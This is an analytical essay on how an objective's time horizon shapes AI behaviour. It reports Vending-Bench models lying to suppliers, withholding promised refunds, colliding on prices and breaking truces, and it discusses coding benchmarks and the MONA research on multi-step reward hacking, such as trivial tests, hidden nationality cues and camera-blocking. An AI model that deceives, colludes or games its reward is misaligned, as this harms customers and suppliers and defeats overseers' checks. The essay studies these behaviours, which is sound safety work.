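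Opus 4.6 set a record in February. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a detailed account of Andon Labs' post, describes how the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it. The model had reasoned that the time spent answering more emails would be worth more than $3.50. That was probably wrong even if only profit mattered, because the model made about $21 a day. At that rate, $3.50 was worth roughly four hours of simulated time, and an email is unlikely to take that long. In its year-end review, the model listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. In the arena, it persuaded all three rivals to agree on prices. When one rival ran short of stock, the model sold it goods at mark-ups of 22% to 75%.

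Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports none of the deception or power-seeking seen in recent Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some price agreements. The model also traded poorly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

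The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a model that lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

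Opus 5 set the record for solo runs in July with $11,182, but its conduct in six arena games drew more attention. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to the Japanese technology news site TechFeed. The winner could afford its refunds, which averaged about $109 a game, but the result doesn't show that they brought in any sales.

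Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports the most recent batch of runs, with six solo runs for each model and four arena games. The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept refusing refunds to customers.

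### Does the last day explain the conduct?

If the cut-off causes the misconduct, misconduct should become more common as day 365 approaches and start on a different date in shorter or longer runs. Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published misconduct rates by month or compared runs of different lengths, so the cut-off's contribution to the misconduct is unproven.

The available dates don't fit a pure last-day effect. Opus 5.5 invented a price list for one new supplier on day 6 and for another, in a different run, on day 200. Grok 4.7 misquoted one wholesaler's price to another on day 303. The testers picked these examples to illustrate a point, so they can't show whether lying becomes more common later, but they show that it starts long before the end. Refunds don't fit a last-day effect either. By the arithmetic above, an agent that expected refunds to keep customers would pay nearly all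 of them until the last weeks, but Opus 5 paid almost none in six simulated years.

Some models plan for the end of the simulated year. Opus 4.8, for example, kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan". Such a note is not evidence of bad conduct, because running down stock before a known closing date is sensible and harms nobody in the simulation.

Broken truces are a more natural place to look for an effect of the cut-off, because an agreement between rivals has value only while there are later days on which to benefit from it. Suppose keeping a price agreement earns an agent $20 a day. Undercutting the others earns it $50 on the first day and $10 a day after that, because they cut their prices too. With n days left, keeping the agreement is worth 20n and breaking it is worth 50 + 10(n − 1), so breaking it pays only in the last three days. If every agent works this out, each has a reason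 to break the agreement a day before the others, and by the same reasoning a day before that, so the agreement can fail from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. But the same cut-off applied to all three models in the July games, so it can't explain why one of them broke 11 truces while the others broke two and one.

When an agent breaks a price agreement, a rival loses but customers gain from the lower prices, whereas refusing a refund hurts the customer. Counting both as misconduct hides whether a last-day effect would help or hurt customers.

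#### Customers have no place in the score

The simplest rival explanation is that the objective counts only the operator's money. Customers affect the score only through what they spend, so the harm of a refused refund doesn't count unless it reduces their spending. In one game, Opus 5 concluded that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty, which closely fits this explanation. A penalty for unpaid refunds would remove this incentive without changing when the game ends.

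Suppliers are in a similar position, and the simulator may reward lying to them. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already paying a discounted price, which its existing supplier had in fact refused, and the new supplier matched the false quote. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticizes Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model can reward promises that no real business would accept.

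#### The instruction

Claude World quotes an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximize the balance. A model could read this as permission to ignore ordinary business ethics, even if the run lasted ten years. In the arena, agents could also report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. TechRepublic cites a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, where a plain instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. The equivalent experiment here would add one sentence about honest dealing to the instruction and keep the one-year horizon.

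#### Awareness of the simulation

Several models described their situation as a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time". Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If models behave badly because they think nobody is real, the results are weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

This awareness doesn't always make conduct worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected that the simulation might punish collusion. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilization. Real businesses would be a better test. A newer benchmark, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has AI models start their own ventures and compete for real profits. Eight of those listed on its page had lost between $18 and $503,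 so there was little profit yet to gain by mistreating customers.

#### Differences between models

None of these explanations accounts for the differences between models in the table, since Andon Labs gave them all the same kind of task and scored them all on the final balance. Opus 4.8 dealt more honestly than the Claude models before and after it. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest score, so honesty need not be part of being bad at business, as a sceptic might claim it was for Opus 4.8. Scoring on the final balance therefore doesn't by itself determine how a model behaves, and the model's training must matter a great deal.

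The horizon may still matter in combination with the other factors. A model that already treats customers as a source of money has a reason to drop them in the last weeks, but a model that pays what it owes does not. To test this directly, testers could run the same model for 90 days, for 365 days, and for 365 days without telling it when the run would end. If refund refusals increased before each announced deadline but not before the hidden one, the known end date would be the cause. To separate this from the other explanations, the testers would also have to make customers buy less after being refused a refund. Otherwise, refusing refunds would be the most profitable policy throughout all three runs.

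### Businesses in which unhappy customers cost money

In CEO-Bench, published in June 2026, the way the agent treats customers affects its later income, a link that Vending-Bench seems to lack. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. As in Vending-Bench 2, the score is the cash at the end, and bankruptcy ends the run early. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation, which brings in new customers faster, while dissatisfied subscribers cancel. The agent can't observe satisfaction directly, so it has to infer it from cancellations, support requests and posts on simulated social media.

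Much of the spending pays off late, so a long horizon matters more here than in a vending business. Take an assumed research project that costs $60,000 and, from 20 days after it starts, raises profit by $400 a day. It pays for itself if:

400 × (500 − 20 − start day) > 60,000

After day 329, new work on the product no longer pays for itself before the run ends, so an agent that maximizes its final cash should stop improving the product, even though customers will go on using it. In the refund example with $1 a week, the cut-off affected fewer than four weeks. Here it affects about a third of the run, because investments that take longer to pay back stop being worthwhile earlier.

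Giving an agent a long horizon doesn't mean it can plan that far ahead. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the starting $1 million. Every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. Opus 4.7 started cutting its spending and saving cash early. This could be a response to the last day, but trying to avoid bankruptcy would produce the same behaviour. The original Vending-Bench showed a cruder failure to look ahead, in which an agent neglected later customers for reasons unrelated to its horizon. In one run of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

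Other designers have repaired different parts of the score. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 days and counts its cash plus all unexpired stock at cost, which restores the terminal value that Vending-Bench 2 dropped. The agent is also fined 1,000 yuan for every expired product it sells. Under that rule, selling the expired chocolate bar would have cost the operator far more than $3.50, whether on the first day or the last. The fine protects customers without lengthening the horizon or giving their welfare its own place in the score, but only from the one harm the designers thought to penalize.

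CEO-Bench's score still ignores what the company is worth beyond its cash at the end of the run. Fable 5 kept a modest number of subscribers throughout, while Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base but lost all of it partway through. The two companies would get the same score if they held the same cash on day 500, even though a buyer on day 501 would pay much more for the one with paying subscribers.

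## Coding benchmarks that stop when the tests pass

A vending-machine agent has to deal with the results of its own decisions for a simulated year. On most coding benchmarks, an agent submits one change to a program, the tests run once, and the score is final. By then the person who asked for the change has it, but any problems it causes later fall to the people who read, fix or extend the code.

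### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (2023), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, set the pattern for these benchmarks. It uses real issues, typically bug reports and feature requests, from popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of edits to that code). According to Epoch AI, the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and should still pass.

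Score = 1 if every test in both sets passes, otherwise 0

The second set partly protects the program's existing users, because a patch that breaks a tested feature scores 0. But nobody has to work on the code again after the tests have run.

Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks in 2023. By late 2025, the top agents on the public leaderboard resolved more than 70%, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Many of these scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with help from 93 developers. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover other programming languages, visual interfaces and larger new features.

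### A quick patch and a clean one

Suppose two patches fix the same bug and pass the same tests. The quick one takes an hour to write and the clean one takes three. Developers then make ten more changes to that part of the program. Each change takes 2 hours with the clean patch and 2.5 hours with the quick one, because they first have to work out what the quick code does.

| Counting stops at | Total hours, quick patch | Total hours, clean patch | Better patch |
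|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | 1 | 3 | Quick |
| First later change | 3.5 | 5 | Quick |
| Fourth later change | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| Tenth later change | 26 | 23 | Clean |

The user who reported the bug is better off with the quick patch, which arrives two hours sooner. But with that patch, the maintainers, who look after the project, spend five more hours on the ten later changes. If the objective discounts each later change by a further factor of γ instead of using a cut-off, the clean patch scores higher only when γ is above about 0.82.

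SWE-bench gives both patches a score of 1, so it doesn't directly favour the quick one. But the two extra hours don't raise the agent's score, so any limit on time or computing costs favours the quick patch. That is reasonable if developers change this code three times or fewer, because the quick patch then takes less work in total. Whether the benchmark's cut-off matters in practice depends on how much extra work agents' patches cause after passing the tests.

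### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers review a patch when it arrives, but they judge it partly on how hard it will be to maintain, so their verdict can serve as a terminal value. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared such verdicts with test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's reviewers examined 15 patches and found none ready to merge into the project's code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do what the issue asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on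 the whole task. Most of this work would come just after the tests pass and scoring stops, since a maintainer would want the fixes before merging.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all now more than a year old. The maintainers accepted 68% of a comparison set of human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this correction, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

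Much of this gap comes from faults that were already present when the tests ran, not from delay. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, and better tests could have caught those faults then. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used additional tests to show that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

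The remaining reason for rejection, poor code quality, includes both breaches of a project's style and code that will be hard to maintain. Only the second will clearly cause problems later. Missing tests could too, because they make later mistakes harder to notice, but METR told the maintainers in the second study to ignore missing tests. METR also stresses that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do. An agent could probably correct some of these faults within minutes if a reviewer pointed them out.

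### Two meanings of "time horizon"

METR is better known for a measure it also calls a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was about an hour. An objective's time horizon, by contrast, is how far into the future it counts outcomes.

A task can take more or less time than the period over which its results are judged. An agent might complete a month's worth of programming and get its final score from tests that run for a minute. A grader could also judge a five-minute fix by the work it causes over the next two years. A rise in METR's measure therefore shows that models can do longer tasks, but not that anyone is following the results for longer.

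### Projects that adopted Cursor

The best evidence from everyday programming comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Projects that use Cursor often store a settings file for the agent. The researchers used these files to date Cursor's adoption in 806 open-source projects, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They then measured how these projects diverged after adoption from 1,380 similar projects without such a file.

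Developers in the adopting projects submitted 55% more changes in the first month and 15% more in the second, after which the gain disappeared. The decline in code quality lasted longer, with warnings from an automatic code checker up 30% on average and a measure of how hard the code is to understand up 42%. A two-month trial would have captured nearly all of the gain in speed but missed much of the decline in quality.

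But this doesn't show that complex code caused the slowdown. A second analysis, which tracked how the speed and quality measures affected each other, did link higher complexity to slower work later, but by its estimates complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit. He and colleagues think it highly plausible that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Much of the extra complexity also came from the projects having more code. With closer controls for size, Cursor increased complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

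Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the people who gained speed early often had to deal with the code later themselves. The researchers don't know which AI models the developers used, and newer models may behave differently.

### Agents that build on their own code

Several benchmarks from 2026 move the cut-off later by giving an agent a series of tasks that build on its own code. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 models worked through chains of related tasks from seven real projects. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could still add features, but they increasingly broke existing ones, and early errors spread into later tasks.

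*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programs that grow over a total of 196 stages. One task starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for other languages, which the agent doesn't know in advance. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool then has to rewrite much of it, which it could have avoided by keeping the language-specific parts separate.

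No model got through every stage of any program. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, and Claude Opus 4.7 managed 8.2%. These figures are low partly because the tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can make the model fail every later stage. On the new tests alone, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%.

The researchers also measured the share of a program's complexity found in highly complex functions. This share grew in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. When they told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average share fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed only 9.2% of the stages. If untidy code were the main cause of later failures, tidier code should have helped, unless the instruction also made the model worse at individual steps. GPT 5.5's score on the new tests alone did fall, to 24.0%.

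Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, changed the weight on later outcomes directly. They had 20 models maintain code for up to 20 rounds and measured progress after each round by the number of tests passed. The overall score is a weighted average:

Score = (γ × progress after round 1 + γ² × progress after round 2 + …) ÷ (γ + γ² + …)

This has the form of a discounted return, except that the researchers normally set γ at 1 or higher, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. With γ at 1.1, round 20 counts about six times as much as round 1, whereas with γ at 0.9 it would count about a seventh as much.

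Raising γ alone moved GPT, MiniMax and DeepSeek models down the ranking and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up, while Claude and Doubao models stayed about where they were. A buyer who needs a program for a week and one who needs to maintain it for years could therefore choose different models from the same test results. But a higher rank at high γ doesn't prove that a model writes cleaner code, because a model that starts slowly and catches up also moves up.

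### The same task on different code

In a long series of coding tasks, an agent may fail the tenth task because its earlier code is bad or because the task is hard. Two studies separate these causes by giving an agent the same task twice, once on code written by human developers and once on code written by an agent.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on tasks from four benchmarks. They removed parts of each program, had an agent write replacements, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried the benchmark's original task on both the human version and the agent's version. The success rate was lower on the agent's version in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent's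 version in two of the benchmarks.

Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted the difference better than standard measures of complexity, which didn't explain it. For example, the code might return a blank value where the human version would have reported a problem. The existing tests had missed these changes, so here too the fault was present at the cut-off but caused trouble only in the next task.

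*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more reassuring result with newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study ran five coding systems on 100 sequences of three tasks each. Agents solved later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier changes instead of the developers'. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass.

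Nearly all of that gap came from the roughly two-thirds of cases in which the code was already failing earlier tests when the next task began. Where the inherited code passed those tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the patches that caused trouble would already have failed SWE-bench. A patch that passed its tests was as good a starting point for the next agent as a human-written one, at least over three tasks.

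The two studies may disagree because Patel and colleagues chose follow-on tasks that depend on the code the agent had rewritten. In the sequences that Pan and colleagues used, more than a quarter of the later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. The typical change by a human developer was also only 17 lines long, which leaves little room for bad design.

### Reasons to stop at the tests

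Test-based grading is cheap, and anyone can rerun the same tests on a new model within minutes and compare the result with older scores. By contrast, one full run of SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Maintainers' time is also expensive. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which maintainers define what they would merge, and reports that they spent more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools.

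Later agents might also repair bad code with so little work that it hardly matters. In the example of the two patches, suppose an agent cleans up the quick patch after the first later change, using the equivalent of one hour of work. The total over ten changes is then 22.5 hours, slightly less than the clean patch's 23. The quick patch is the better choice whenever the repair takes less than an hour and a half. *The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection of code. But part of its evidence is the rise in SWE-bench scores, which don't measure the later work in dispute.

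So far, agents rarely make such repairs unprompted. When the inherited code in Pan and colleagues' study failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of attempts ended with every test passing. The agents couldn't see those tests, and nobody had asked them to repair the old faults, so this result is weak evidence of how much work a requested repair would take.

Both comparisons also used an agent for the later work. A person may find an agent's code harder to follow than another agent does. Patel and colleagues left out a comparison with people because it would have required recruiting many developers.

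## Training on a short horizon on purpose, and what agents learn

Coding benchmarks stop at the tests mainly because tests are inexpensive to run. Some safety researchers recommend a short horizon for a different reason. An agent rewarded for later outcomes can learn to set them up over several steps, each of which looks harmless, even if its overseer would reject the result. Short-horizon training, usually called myopic training, removes the incentive for such preparation by rewarding each action only for its immediate result or for approval given at once.

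In most of the earlier cases, a short horizon hurt people whose benefits came late. Here, designers choose a short horizon to protect people from an agent that would pursue later rewards the objective counts by mistake. Whether this works depends on who looks ahead in the agent's place, and on whether an agent trained for one step considers only that step when it acts.

### How MONA works

Designers can rarely write down a reward that matches exactly what they want, so a system may earn a high reward in a way they would reject if they understood it. This is called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that need several. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single answer, but an agent that disables a check and later exploits its absence needs at least two steps, neither of which would earn the reward alone. Multi-step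 hacks are harder to catch, partly because the early steps can undermine the evaluation of the later ones.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest total of:

Immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

Immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

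Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent plays through an episode, and the designers split the record into single steps and add the approval to each step's reward. They then train the agent on each step as if nothing followed it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

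Approval is therefore a terminal value, like the estimate that Pardo and colleagues added when a robot's training episode stopped early. But the robot's estimate came from rewards it went on to collect, so a hack that increased later rewards would have raised it. Approval rises only if the overseer expects the action to help.

A short horizon doesn't make the agent perform worse if the overseer is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent learns an optimal policy if approval equals the value of what follows under the best possible policy. If approval is instead based on the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

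They also prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present step, for example by making a poor action look promising. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may keep habits from earlier training or find a hack by accident.

### Three comparisons with ordinary training

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and approval, so only the horizon differed. This isolates the effect of the horizon better than the shopping experiments with hindsight did, because in those the evaluator who judged later also knew more.

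In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote the program. It earned up to 0.1 for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and up to 1 for the share of those tests that its program passed. Suppose a program would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set. The model would earn a total of 0.8 with the thorough tests and 1.1 with the trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. If only the first step's reward counts, both sets earn 0.1.

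The ordinary agent did learn to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave much room for improvement.)

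In the second task, the model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and another model penalized any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always followed nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

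The ordinary agent scored higher than that by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but questioned the thin margin of an English teacher with the same figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4.

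For 30 of every 100 applicants in this data, cash flow and nationality point to opposite decisions. An agent that follows nationality lends to those with the favoured nationality, while one that follows cash flow lends to those with sound finances, so the shorter horizon changed who would get a loan. The unfairness came from the reward for the decision, and correcting that reward would have removed the incentive to favour a nationality at any horizon. MONA's advantage is that it helped without that correction.

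The third task is a game on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push both in. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the dishonest one 20, they earn 0.94 and 1.80. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original researchers' released data for neural-network agents:

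| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also retrained an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so its effect goes beyond keeping agents from discovering the trick.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various signals to coordinate this but settled into normal bidding, as they did under MONA.

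### Choosing the horizon

MONA can also use a horizon of several steps. In the camera game, Farquhar and colleagues tested horizons from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at short horizons and became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

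A designer therefore wants a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack. If pushing in a box takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, a horizon between the two would work. The researchers made the agent use up to three boxes to block the camera, and confirmed that a more complicated hack leaves a wider range of workable horizons. Outside a game, though, designers seldom know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

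For this purpose a cut-off is safer than a discount factor, because it ignores later steps completely, while a discount factor leaves some weight on every one. The same complete disregard for later years was the problem with the liver score. A longer horizon doesn't always mean more foresight, though. In an example Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

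### When approval depends on outcomes

Approval works only if the overseer gives it without using the outcome. To show this, the researchers changed the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting that copy decide on the loan, and using the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but hinting at nationality now raised its reward immediately, so it again learned to hint.

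Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the strictest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In a looser method, used in the main experiments, the overseer asks how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice a nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the biased summary. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the whole episode and passes the rewards back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

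This advice seems to conflict with the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, where feedback after the outcome made a chatbot more honest. Farquhar and colleagues regard such feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, which takes only one step. For superhuman systems, they expect foresight combined with other safeguards to be safer. The two results are compatible because a different measurement was wrong in each. In the shopping experiments, the immediate rating was misleading, while the later feedback correctly reflected whether the television had 8K resolution. In the loan task, the later measurement was the biased one. So a longer horizon helps people when later measurements are more accurate than early ones, and can harm them when they are less accurate.

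### Whose foresight counts

Under MONA, the overseer's foresight replaces the agent's. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what people gain and lose from that.

| Plan | Benefit and reward now | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Later benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hack | 0 | 0 | 12 | −5 |
| Good but unforeseen | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

MONA chooses the familiar plan, which scores 5, while the other two plans score 0 and 1. Ordinary training chooses the hack, and people lose 5. In a task with no hack, ordinary training chooses the unforeseen plan, and people gain 9. If a fraction p of tasks contains such a hack, people gain an average of 9 − 14p from ordinary training and 5 from MONA, so MONA is better if more than about 29% of tasks contain one.

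Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the lost plans with a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The reward in Go was reliable because the rules define winning exactly. In a less well-defined task, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant, unexpected plan from one that exploits a flaw in the reward.

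MONA still doesn't protect people whom the overseer overlooks. Suppose a neighbour also loses 6 units next year under the familiar plan, and the overseer hasn't thought of this person. MONA will still choose the plan. Ordinary training would do no better if the reward also left out the neighbour. But if the reward counted the neighbour's loss when it occurred, ordinary training, unlike MONA, could learn to avoid the harm even if nobody had predicted it. Myopic training therefore protects people best against harms that the reward leaves out and the overseer would not encourage. It is a poor choice where the reward is accurate but the overseer has limited foresight.

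Immediate approval can also be mistaken, as it was for the flattering GPT-4o update, and MONA doesn't help with hacks that take one step. Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. They wanted to have MONA ready for systems whose plans humans can't evaluate.

Human overseers can't judge every step of a large training run, so a practical version would probably need a model trained to give approval. Heath tried this in the camera game. One classifier estimated the chance that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

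Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacks is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA's main advantage is that nobody has to recognize a hack.

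### Short-sighted agents that cooperated with their future selves

The argument so far has assumed that an agent's behaviour has the same horizon as its objective, but the two can differ. The designer sets the objective's horizon, while the behaviour's horizon shows in how much present reward the agent gives up for later reward. An agent may also look impatient only because it lacks the skill to make or carry out a longer plan.

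Early evidence of a mismatch comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They trained simple agents with γ = 0 on a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here each agent played against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
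|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is the better policy for any γ above 0.5, but an agent with γ = 0 should always defect.

With plain training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, although γ was still 0. By the time of each comparison, an agent that had been cooperating had benefited from its earlier moves, so it tended to score higher and be copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons strengthened the effect.

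Cooperation could also arise without selection. In three of five runs, agents trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because these agents usually repeated their last move, their cooperation mostly followed cooperation, where it earns 0, and their defection mostly followed defection, where it earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better for the present step than it was.

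As a remedy, the researchers rotated the agents through separate copies of the game, so that each agent's sacrifice benefited the next one to arrive. This largely restored defection. But rotating the agents didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, whose users gradually became more interested in whatever the system showed them and left if they disliked it. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and changed the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps, which made the audience easier to predict but left the departed users with nothing.

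The experiments used toy agents, and the news simulation was built on the assumption that recommendations change people. They are mainly of historical interest, but the mechanism requires only that somebody select agents by their results. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot with MONA and releases the one that keeps the most customers for a month. MONA trains each version on single steps, but the company's choice between them has a one-month horizon. Choosing one of ten is weak pressure compared with thousands of training updates, but the pressure grows if the company builds each new version from the last winner.

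### Greedy agents where patience pays

Language models have shown the opposite mismatch, acting greedily when their instructions reward patience. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses to earn as much as possible.

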